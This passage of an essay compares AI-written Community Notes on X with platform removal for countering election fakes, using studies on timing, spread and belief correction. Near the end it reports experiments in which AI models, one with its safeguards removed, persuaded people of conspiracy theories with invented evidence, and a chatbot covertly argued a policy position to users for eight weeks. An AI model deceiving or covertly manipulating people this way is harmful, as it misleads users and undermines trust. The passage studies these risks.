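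Laprevotte proposes a different rule, under which X would publish a note once the evidence from its raters was at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence behind five notes already published. Adding this rule to the existing system would have published 39% more notes in X's past data. A random sample of raters found the added notes about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had chosen, but less helpful than X's published notes as a whole (86% helpful against 91%). The rule would also make it easier for a coordinated group to get a note published.

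Adding raters or lowering the bar does little to get a note published when the two sides disagree about it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes such a case. An influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press website as it updated the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, and presented the changing numbers as proof of fraud against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials all disputed the claim. People and AI writers both proposed notes, but none got the ratings needed for publication.

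DiResta's AI note writer, which drafts notes on US election claims for DiResta to approve, also has trouble getting information from officials. Many official websites block automated visitors, and election officials often answer rumours on social media, where the program cannot always read their replies. It then has to wait for a journalist to publish the same facts. A language model does not know what happened at the polling place, so correcting a new rumour requires someone who does.

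The failure is clearest with election claims. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports on a NewsGuard study done before the November 2026 midterms, a year after AI writers arrived. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false election claims it examined on X. Platforms in Ireland did somewhat better, acting on about 15% of the election disinformation that EDMO Ireland reported. But those platforms were responding to urgent reports, and the two samples cover different countries and claims, so the comparison does not show that takedown is more reliable.

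## Whether corrections come in time, compared with removal

On X, about three quarters of a false post's shares happen before a note appears under it. Removal also tends to come late, often later than notes. But removal stops all the remaining spread, while a note stops only part of it. The comparison depends on how soon each arrives, how much spread it then prevents, and how many posts it reaches.

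### How quickly posts spread

A post's half-life is the time it takes to collect half of its views or shares. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, repeatedly counted views of the same tweets and put the median half-life at about 80 minutes. On average, tweets drew the most views per second 72 seconds after posting. After 24 hours, about 95% of tweets were gaining no meaningful number of views.

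Posts that attract notes circulate longer. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, collected minute-by-minute repost counts for 237,677 English posts on which someone had proposed a note. Posts that later received a published note took an average of 6.25 hours to reach half the reposts they got in their first 36 hours. On Facebook, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* that 90% of engagement with posts came within 30 hours.

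For an ordinary tweet, almost any response after the first few hours is too late. When a fake goes viral, corrections and removal both have more time, but still only hours.

### How long a note takes

Chuai and colleagues found that the median published note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. The average was 61.4 hours, because some notes came days later. The fastest took about 74 minutes, and only 5.2% appeared within four hours.

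Laprevotte also reports that notes appear after an average delay of 26 hours, and that roughly 80% of a post's engagement has already happened by the time the note appears. The 26-hour figure comes from a 2025 study by Mohammadi and colleagues. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites it for January 2021 to January 2025, so it predates AI writers. The paper does not specify whether the delay runs from the post or from the submission of the note, but Laprevotte takes it to run from the post.

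Laprevotte bases the 80% on two 2024 studies, one of them by Chuai and colleagues. The figure can be checked by comparing how much notes reduce later spread with how much they reduce total spread. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) reports that notes cut later reposts by 46.1% but total reposts by only 11.6%, so about a quarter of reposts (11.6 ÷ 46.1) were still to come when the notes appeared. The results of Chuai and colleagues also imply about a quarter. For views, the two reductions were 13.5% and 5.5%, which leaves about 41% still to come. So 80% is roughly right for reposts but too high for views, which matter more because they reflect how many people see the fake.

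AI writers can draft a note in minutes, but they have to wait for X to send them the post. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 the median post was 604 minutes old when it reached the strictest of the four feeds that AI writers use. The median age was 597 and 529 minutes in the next two feeds and 185 minutes in the loosest, where a tenth of posts arrived within nine minutes.

Publication adds more delay. Laprevotte estimates that X takes 20 minutes to feed new ratings into its scoring system and then holds an approved note for about 45 minutes before showing it. Even if drafting and rating took no time, a note on the median post would appear after four hours and 10 minutes in the loosest feed and after more than 11 hours in the strictest. The real delays are longer because volunteers need time to rate the note.

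Still, access to the loosest feed has made AI faster than people in many cases. Li and Bakker's AI writer usually submitted notes after human writers did, but by June 2026 X's own Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed notes.

The newest measurements suggest that people now write notes quickly, but X shows few of them and takes more than a day to publish some. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, sampled 10% of the replies in which X users asked Grok to check a post in January and February 2026. Grok usually answered within seconds. Contributors wrote a note on 15.6% of the 29,294 posts in the final sample, and the median note was ready half an hour after the question to Grok. X showed a note on only 3.3% of the posts. Laprevotte found that the slowest tenth of the notes X published between November 2025 and August 2026 took more than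 35.6 hours.

The 3.3% figure understates how often false posts get notes, because many of the questioned posts were accurate. When Grok gave a true or false verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true, and X does not display notes that vouch for a post, although contributors wrote 2,981 of them. This leaves a gap in the defence against the liar's dividend, since a note displayed under a real video cannot confirm that the video is real. Grok judged about 9,260 of the posts false. Even if all 968 displayed notes had been on those posts, they would have covered only about 10% of them.

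More AI notes may not bring faster publication. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of submitted notes rose 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell 35%, so total ratings grew by only about 3%. Published notes may also not stay up, because later ratings can change the outcome. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on political posts were more likely to disappear.

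### Why notes seem to cut spread by 62%, 15% or nothing

Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes between March and June 2023, of which 6,757 had a note published. To estimate how each of the 6,757 would have spread without its note, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without published notes that matched its growth in views, likes, replies and reposts until the note appeared. They then compared each post with its control over the next 48 hours. As a check, they reran the analysis as if each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect in that hour.

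Chuai and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design to compare how reposting changed after a note was published on a post with how it changed on matched posts without notes. Notes reduced later reposts by 62.0% on average. The reduction grew from 38.6% in the first hour to 68.2% in the twelfth.

The gap between 46% and 62% comes mostly from the different periods studied. For the months that Slaughter and colleagues covered, Chuai and colleagues' monthly estimates ranged from about 46% to 55%. Chuai and colleagues' estimates rose from about 25% in the first two months of the public programme, in late 2022, to 70.5% by mid-2024.

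Both figures describe what happens after a note appears. Over the whole life of a post the reductions are much smaller, 11.6% for Slaughter and colleagues and 15.3% for Chuai and colleagues, because most reposts have already happened. The results by speed show how much lateness costs:

| Time from post to note | Cut in later reposts | Cut in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
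| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

These are Slaughter and colleagues' estimates for four equal groups of posts. In the group whose notes took longest to appear, later views rose by 13.6%, perhaps because the note drew attention to a post that people had stopped seeing. In a simulation where every note appeared two hours after the post, Chuai and colleagues estimated that total reposts would fall by 53.1%.

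The study that found no effect, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023), measured the programme as a whole. It compared tweets from before and after Twitter made notes public, first in the United States in October 2022 and then worldwide that December, and found no evidence that the roll-out reduced retweets or likes of misleading tweets. Notes could still have had the effects reported in the other two studies. In the larger Chuai dataset, only about 15% of the posts with a proposed note had one published. If a published note cuts a post's total reposts by 15.3%, the average cut across all those posts is about 2%, which would be easy to miss. The roll-out study also ended in April 2023, when notes were slower to appear and each had less effect than later.

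The results by kind of post are encouraging for synthetic disinformation. In Chuai and colleagues' data, notes cut later reposts by 64.4% on posts with images or video and by 53.9% on posts without. Slaughter and colleagues found some of the largest effects where the note's writer had flagged altered media. Both samples predate the AI writers and today's video generators. Slaughter and colleagues also warn that these differences between kinds of post may not be causal.

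Some notes also lead users to delete their own posts. X users had deleted 17.3% of posts with published notes, compared with 9.8% of posts without them. To test whether the notes were the reason, Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above X's publication threshold with posts whose notes fell just short. The odds of deletion were about twice as high just above the threshold. Someone who shared a fake by mistake may delete it, but the maker of a malicious fake has little reason to.

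### How long removal takes

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to file a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions in a public database. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the 2024 records to measure how long illegal content had been online before removal. The average delay was about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube.

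These averages mix very different kinds of content. Copyright violations made up about 92% of YouTube's records and took far longer to remove than hate speech, which YouTube removed after 12 days on average. TikTok took 5 days for defamation, 6 for intimate images posted without consent and 54 for fraud. The sample also contains only content that platforms classed as illegal, which is less than 1% of what they moderate. Most political fakes are legal, so any action platforms take against them is under their own rules.

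*Automated Transparency* (2024) covers all kinds of decisions and reports a much shorter average of 3.9 days for content posted after the database opened in September 2023. That average is too low because those posts were at most a few months old and the slowest decisions had not yet been made. For content posted before the database opened, the average was 457.9 days.

Truong and colleagues then simulated how illegal posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts when posts were removed at different speeds. When removal took nine hours or less on average, it prevented about 95% or more of the spread. With an average delay of one day, it prevented about 60% of views, and beyond 46 days it had almost no effect on how much illegal content circulated. They note that earlier work, including a 2023 article by Schneider and Rizoiu, also found that removal does less good the longer it takes.

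Measured half-lives suggest that late removal does even less than the simulation implies. Suppose that views of a post tail off exponentially, and that removal times vary in the same way around their average. Then:

share of views prevented = average age of the post when viewed ÷ (that age + average removal delay)

With a half-life of six hours, the average view comes 8.7 hours after posting. Removal with an average delay of one day then prevents about 27% of views (8.7 ÷ 32.7), less than half the simulation's figure, probably because simulated posts circulate for longer than real ones. The formula gives about 6% for TikTok's average delay of six days and about 1% for Facebook's 31 days. Published notes on X reduced total views by 5.5%, about the same as the estimate for TikTok and more than the one for Facebook.

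Facebook's removals after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 fit the low estimate. The company began removing older posts nearly a week after the attack, and Goldstein and colleagues estimated that this prevented less than 1% of the engagement the posts would still have had. They recommended studying ways to slow the spread of posts instead.

Platforms act much faster once somebody reports a post. Most say their median response time is under 24 hours, and Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before anyone notices the content. Legal deadlines cannot shorten that part, because India's three-hour limit starts with an order and the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour limit starts with a request from the person shown. Earlier detection would help removal as much as it helps notes, and users' questions to Grok could alert moderators as well as AI writers. In the Connolly case,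 the Electoral Commission spotted the video within minutes, so detection was not the obstacle.

### Copies and repeat offenders

A note or a removal applies to one post, but a fake can have many copies. X now automatically attaches a published note to other posts with the same image or link, and a platform removing a file can similarly search for identical copies. Neither method works across platforms unless they cooperate. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, people matched claims that had received notes on X with posts on Bluesky, a rival network, over two weeks in May and June 2026. Some of the Bluesky posts appeared before the note on X and others after it, so if Bluesky had reused the notes, only the later posts could have carried a correction from the start.

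Facebook's removal of the Connolly bulletin did not affect the copy on X, and a note on Facebook would not have either. Copies in private chats are harder to address because moderators and note writers cannot see them. Counterspeech has a small advantage there, since someone who receives the video can still ask a chatbot about it.

Neither remedy seems to do much to change what people post next. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) followed accounts for 28 days before and after a note appeared on one of their posts, and compared them with accounts whose posts had notes that X never published. It detected no drop in misleading posts.

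Removing accounts has a mixed record as well. On 8 January 2021, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the affected accounts became less active, but their vaccine posts became more viral and contained worse information. Vaccine-sceptical accounts produced a growing share of tweets about vaccines even though Twitter kept removing content and accounts.

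### A worked comparison

A simple model puts timing, effect and coverage together:

share of spread prevented = share of posts acted on × share of spread still to come × cut in that later spread

For a removal, the cut in later spread is 100%. For a note, it is 46%, using Slaughter and colleagues' figure for reposts.

When somebody acts on a post, the effect depends on how much of its spread is already over. If 80% is over, a removal prevents the remaining 20%, while a note prevents 46% of that, or about 9% of the total. If only 20% is over, a note prevents 46% of the remaining 80%, or about 37% of the total, and a removal has to come before about 63% of the spread is over to prevent more. Even an instant note prevents only 46%, so a removal that comes before 54% of the spread is over always prevents more than a note.

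With a half-life of six hours, the post reaches 20% of its spread in just under two hours, 63% in about nine hours and 80% in about 14. To prevent 37% of the spread, a note would therefore have to appear within two hours, and almost no notes in Chuai and colleagues' data appeared that early.

If the Connolly bulletin spread at that rate, Facebook's removal after almost 12 hours, or two half-lives, prevented about a quarter of the spread. A note would have prevented as much if it had appeared a little over five hours after the video went up. About one in eight published notes in the same data appeared within 5.75 hours.

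The two remedies also work together. Suppose a note appears after 20% of the spread, and the platform removes the post when, without the note, it would have reached 80%. The note prevents about 37% of the total spread and the removal a further 11%, so together they prevent about 48%. A platform that publishes a note while its moderators decide therefore prevents more of the spread than one that uses only one remedy.

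If X had removed the posts in Slaughter and colleagues' study at the moment the notes appeared, it would have prevented about 25% of their reposts and about 41% of their views. The notes prevented 11.6% of reposts and 5.5% of views.

Most false posts, however, get neither remedy. NewsGuard found notes on about 7% of the false election claims it examined before the 2026 midterms, and platforms in Ireland acted on about 15% of the election disinformation that EDMO Ireland reported. The table uses these as rough coverage rates:

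| Remedy and timing | Prevented per post acted on | Coverage | Prevented across all false posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note after 80% of spread | 9% | 7% | 0.6% |
| Removal after 80% of spread | 20% | 15% | 3.0% |
| Note after 20% of spread | 37% | 7% | 2.6% |
| Removal after 63% of spread | 37% | 15% | 5.5% |

In every row, more than nine tenths of the spread continues. Raising coverage from 7% to 14% would help as much as doubling the effect of each note, which is the best argument for AI writers, even if each note still comes late. The coverage rates make removal look better than it is, because researchers had reported all the Irish items urgently and some of the platforms' actions were labels. Removal rates also differ by type of content. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that, among tweets posted in September 2022, scams and adult content had disappeared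 more often than hate speech five months later.

The model treats the 46% effect as constant, although it falls to 6% for notes that take more than two days. It also measures reposts rather than views. Using the 13.5% figure for views, a removal prevents more views than even an instant note unless more than 86% of views have already happened. But the model also ignores the benefit of warning people who still see the post. If a note also stopped half of those viewers from believing the fake, it would prevent about 57% of the later harm, not 13.5%. This calculation does not show whether notes persuade that many people.

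The model also covers only one copy on one platform, and it leaves out everyone who saw the fake before the correction or removal. It assumes that every post acted on is false, so it ignores the greater harm of mistakenly removing an accurate post than of mistakenly correcting one.

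## Whether AI corrections change what people believe

If a note stopped half of the people who still saw a fake from believing it, it would prevent far more harm than its small effect on views suggests. Experiments suggest that a short warning or fact-check has roughly this effect on people who read it. AI can also write a long argument tailored to one believer's own reasons. Such arguments have shifted the beliefs of people who seemed impossible to persuade with facts, but those people had agreed to read them.

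### What a short correction achieves

In a widely cited 2023 meta-analysis, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled 75 studies of false claims about science and concluded that attempts to debunk them were "on average, not successful". Their adjusted estimate of the effect was d = 0.11, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. Here d is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary.

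In *Meaningless Means #4*, on the blog Data Colada, Simmons (2025) showed why the figure misleads. Suppose people rate a false claim at 20 out of 100 before anyone argues for it, 70 afterwards, and 40 after reading a correction. The correction removed 30 of the 50 points that the argument added, and 20 remained. Chan and Albarracín counted reductions like the 30 as positive and remaining effects like the 20 as negative, then averaged them. Here that gives 5, although the correction undid three fifths of the increase in belief.

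Simmons separated the effect of corrections (0.48) from the persistence of false beliefs (0.39), but warned readers not to quote either number because the underlying studies differ so much. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues made the same criticism in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) and estimated that 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis took it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing.

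In a published reply, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the combined average, partly because only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects. They had wanted to know whether corrections eliminate a false belief, not just weaken it. But they estimated the effect of corrections alone at 0.39. If people's ratings follow a bell curve, about 65% of those who read a correction would then believe the claim less than the average person who did not. The true effect may be smaller, since Chan and Albarracín also found signs that studies of failed corrections go unpublished.

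Belief in conspiracy theories is harder to change. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reports on a meta-analysis that found debunking modestly reduced belief, and that fact-checks and alternative explanations worked best. *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis, found that corrections worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons for the false claim. A voter who has explained to friends why a fake must be real may therefore be harder to correct than one who has only watched it.

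A falsehood sometimes continues to influence people after it has been corrected, which is called the continued influence effect. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) told people something about a person's behaviour and then retracted it. The retracted claim still affected their impression of the person in one experiment, but they fully discounted it in the other two.

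Corrections also wear off. Across two experiments with 6,983 people, *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports that fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effect had largely faded within two weeks. Simple reminders made it last longer. Two weeks is long enough to counter a fake released three days before a vote, but in a pension debate that lasts a year, someone would have to repeat the correction many times. That is a lot of work for a fact-checker and almost none for a program.

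### Backfire and other side effects

The backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it targets, now looks rare. Researchers once feared that corrections could backfire by threatening people's loyalties or by repeating the claim until it felt familiar. Repetition does make claims seem truer, but *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* notes that studies have failed to reproduce a backfire from repeating a claim inside its correction.

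A note can also reach people who never saw the fake. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested whether corrections shown on their own backfire, in three experiments with 1,156 people. They did not, either immediately or a week later, although the evidence was mixed for people who doubted the correction. This weakens the objection that a city clerk who answers a deepfake does more harm by repeating the accusation.

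*Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* argues that corrections usually make people's beliefs more accurate at first, but that false beliefs last because this gain fades or is undone when politicians and media repeat more congenial claims.

Corrections can also change how people judge other content. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which labelling some false headlines made unlabelled ones seem more accurate. This is a serious problem if most false posts on X carry no note. They also cite survey experiments in which fact-checks and media literacy lessons lowered belief in false information but also made true information seem less credible. Removal may also make the remaining posts seem more accurate, if viewers assume that a platform has already taken down the fakes.

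### Warnings on deepfakes

In the California and Hawaii lawsuits, the states' experts called deepfakes "sticky", and the plaintiffs' expert in Hawaii replied that false text is sticky too. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) have since tested how much a deepfake still influences viewers who know it is fake, in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*.

In their first two experiments, American participants watched a one-minute video that appeared to have been secretly filmed in a bar. In it, a fictional local official called John Carter admitted taking a bribe. The researchers had swapped one actor's face for another's. Some participants first read a warning that this video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which slot-machine noise covered the incriminating words. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not) through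 0 (impossible to say) to +3 (definitely yes).

In the first experiment, with 175 people, those who saw the deepfake after the warning gave an average rating of 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group. The second, with 275 people, added more groups:

| What participants saw | Average guilt rating | Share who thought Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
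| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, warning that this video was fake | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Real video, general warning | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Real video, false warning that it was fake | 1.29 | 65.8% |
| Control video | −0.29 | 10.4% |

The deepfake alone raised the average rating 2.43 points above the control group's, and the specific warning reduced that increase by 1.52 points, or about 63%. On the other measure, the warning removed about 52% of the video's influence. These estimates are rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people.

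A third experiment used a newer kind of video, made entirely with generative AI, in which a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Of the British participants who saw it without a warning, 87.5% believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56.0% of those who saw it with a warning. The experiment had 223 participants across all its groups, some of whom saw a real version.

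Some viewers ignored the warning, but in each experiment, between 45% and 54% of participants who saw a warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on what it showed.

Viewers had some reason to be influenced by the video even after the warning, because they had little else to go on. The warning told them that the footage was fake but not that Carter was innocent, so they might have suspected that someone had faked a confession to expose a real crime. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that the fictional setting may explain part of the result. A correction that also shows the accused person is innocent should work better, but an official falsely accused of taking a bribe in private can only deny it.

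Discrediting the person shown in a deepfake does not seem to make warnings more effective. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes two further experiments in which a deepfaked witness accused someone of wrongdoing. A specific warning again only partly reduced judgements of guilt, and it worked no better when people were also given reasons to distrust the witness. Deepfakes can also damage reputations when viewers are not fooled. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports a two-country experiment in which participants found the altered videos far less believable than genuine ones, yet the videos still hurt the politicians in them.

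The table also shows that a general warning about deepfakes lowered the rating for the genuine confession from 2.18 to 1.49, a small example of the liar's dividend. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason, and say that anyone labelling a particular video should be certain it is fake.

The experiments do not show that fake video resists correction more than fake text, because they compared deepfakes with real videos, not with articles. Gillian Murphy, who led a study of whether deepfakes create false memories, told reporters that the findings did not point to a "uniquely powerful threat" compared with older methods, according to Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories*. The states' experts were right that deepfakes resist correction, but they have not shown that deepfakes resist it more than other lies do.

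Whether a note can match a takedown depends on how much the warning reduces belief. In the earlier invented example, a fake misleads one viewer in five, and the platform either removes it after 30,000 views or adds a note after 5,000, with another 100,000 views still to come. To match removal, the note must cut the share of later viewers who are misled by 75%. At 60%, close to what the specific warning achieved, 9,000 people are misled, compared with 6,000 under removal. The note would still mislead fewer people than removal if fewer than 62,500 people saw the video after the note appeared. These figures overstate how well the note would work, because participants in the experiments read the warning before they watched.

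### Arguing with believers

A language model can give dozens of reasons to doubt a claim, while a warning gives none. Most research on AI-generated arguments has used conspiracy theories, which are older and better documented than a new deepfake, so the results may not fully carry over.

Research on this question grew quickly from 2024, when Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a conversation with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction was still present two months later. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they repeated the experiment, removing one component at a time to find out why it worked.

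Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A model summed up the belief in a sentence, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). People who rated it below 50 left the study. The model then argued against the belief over three messages, and the participant rated it again. The first study had 1,290 American participants, who talked to a GPT-4 model in one of several versions:

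| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. Without facts, the model relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and its effect fell by about two thirds. The study could reliably detect only gaps of about six or seven points, so it may have missed smaller differences.

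In a second study, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, belief fell more, from 80.5 to 65.9. It fell by 1.4 points in a control group that chatted with the AI about an unrelated subject. Of those who had started above 50, 23% finished below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Most people therefore still leaned towards the theory, though with less confidence.

Costello and colleagues report this effect as d = 0.88, more than twice the figure for ordinary corrections, but the two are hard to compare. Only people above the midpoint could take part, so their starting ratings varied little, and dividing by that small standard deviation makes d large. Ratings after the standard conversation in the first study had a standard deviation of 24.6, and dividing the same 13-point difference by that gives about 0.53. A review of nine AI trials found an average reduction in conspiracy belief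 of 0.45, so AI dialogue may be only somewhat stronger than a good fact-check. It stands out more because it works on committed believers and its effect seems to last.

Participants who distrusted AI moved less, but still by about 11 points. People who said the theory was very important to their worldview moved by 9.8 points and others by 14.7, a difference that could be due to chance. In earlier work by members of the same group, the effect was similar when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests that the arguments themselves changed people's beliefs, rather than any special respect for machines.

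The finding most relevant to a social media platform is that a single message answering the participant's own reasons retained an estimated 79% of the full effect of a conversation, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. But that message was very different from a Community Note on X, which gives every reader the same reasons and has room for only about 45 words. Even the shortened conversations in the first study averaged 588 words, or nearly 200 per reply.

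Much of AI's persuasive advantage over people seems to come from the volume of text it produces, an advantage it loses in a short corrective note. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI competed against ordinary people, professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when they had chosen their issues, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But after coaching, the experts were as persuasive as an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

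The benefit also seems limited to the claim under discussion, so AI would have to answer each new fake separately. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that AI conversations lowered belief in false items but did not give people a lasting ability to tell true from false.

### From a paid conversation to a feed

The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers. Costello and colleagues removed anyone who failed an attention check, and in their second study they turned away 483 people who tried to take part on a mobile device, where much scrolling takes place. Among those who remained, 5.1% of people in the standard condition dropped out, compared with 0.8% of those who had one message to read.

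In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with web search and other features of commercial products, and had registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

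Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In votes on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, those effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Part of the reason is that the argument rarely came up. Participants were paid for at least ten conversations a week, and the researchers added extra prompts about the economy after the first five weeks, but 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. But low exposure does not explain the whole gap. Among people who received the argument because of the group they were in, the estimated effect was 0.068, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open chat, and it appeared while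 the user was trying to do something else.

Unlike this covert persuasion, a corrective note can state openly that a video is fake, and Costello and colleagues found that such openness reduces the effect only slightly. The covert chatbot also argued about a policy, on which people may reasonably disagree, while a correction can point to a fact. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that notes fail, but good evidence against expecting a reply that people scroll past to match the results of a 20-minute study.

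A less persuasive correction can change more minds if more people read it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fake has convinced 20,000 people. If 1% of them complete a conversation with an AI and 23% of those change their minds, the conversations correct 46 people. If half of the 20,000 read a single message that changes the minds of only 5%, it corrects 500. The example leaves open who would take up such conversations, but about 11% of believers would have to complete one to match the message at these rates.

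### The same methods work for falsehood

If facts persuade, invented facts may too, since few people can check them during a conversation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it.

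The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the difference in size was small enough to be chance. The standard model, with its safeguards in place, produced similar results and almost never refused. Participants rated the AI that misled them as more informative than the one that argued against the theory, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to the misleading one.

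Debunking did have some advantages. In the first experiment, arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. When the researchers admitted the deception to misled participants and had the AI rebut each false claim in a second conversation, belief dropped to 5.8 points below where it had started. A correction outside the experiment would probably do less, because people who spread disinformation rarely admit it and rebuttals rarely come immediately.

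Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, and left its power to debunk them almost unchanged at 11.0 points. The model sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to defend. It could still mislead by choosing true facts and leaving out their context, and a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time would miss this.

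Developers' safeguards varied widely. In the fourth experiment, the researchers explicitly allowed four models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, lowering belief by 14 points. This shows that a company can build a persuasive model that is hard to make lie, which supports asking toolmakers to take precautions. Such precautions do not help against someone who runs a free model with its safeguards removed, and takedowns cannot remove a lie told in a private chat.

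The fourth experiment also found a difference between what people believed and what they would say in public. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion who said they would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who said they would share one opposing it rose by 22. Arguments in favour affected sharing much less, even when they came from the three models that had raised belief. The difference favours counterspeech if believers talked out of a theory also stop spreading it, but the posts were mock-ups, and the experiment recorded only what people said they would share.

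## Who sees corrections and who accepts them

Participants in persuasion experiments read a correction because researchers show it to them. On a social media platform, people have to come across a correction and then decide whether to trust its source.

A false post has four audiences. The first is the person who made or shared it. The second is that person's followers, who are often inclined to believe it. The third is bystanders who see it without holding a firm opinion. Chung and colleagues call them the "movable middle" because they are the most open to persuasion. The fourth is people who saw the fake, perhaps on another platform, and will never return to the post.

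| Audience | AI counterspeech that can reach them | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A note, or a reply in the thread | May already know the post is false |
| Inclined followers | A note, if they see the post after it appears, or a conversation, if they agree to one | Little reason to ask or agree |
| Undecided bystanders | A note, or a chatbot, if they ask | Many see the post before its note, and few ask |
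| People who saw it and left | A chatbot, if they ask later | Corrections rarely follow them |

Many people see a false post before its correction appears. Slaughter and colleagues' figures imply that about 59% of a post's views on X come before its note is attached, and that excludes views of copies on other platforms. A takedown does not reach these early viewers either, but it protects later ones whether or not they would have believed a correction.

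### Do fact-checks reach the people who saw the claim?

In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler combined a survey with the web browsing records of 2,525 Americans from the last weeks of that campaign. Of the 111 people they identified who had read an article that fact-checkers had debunked, only three had also read the fact-check.

In the same data, however, 42% of people who had visited an untrustworthy site also read at least one fact-check, compared with 12% of everyone else. This is probably because people who read a lot of political news read more of every kind. The fact-checks they read were mostly about claims other than the ones they had seen on those sites. AI counterspeech could help because it can answer a specific claim where it appears.

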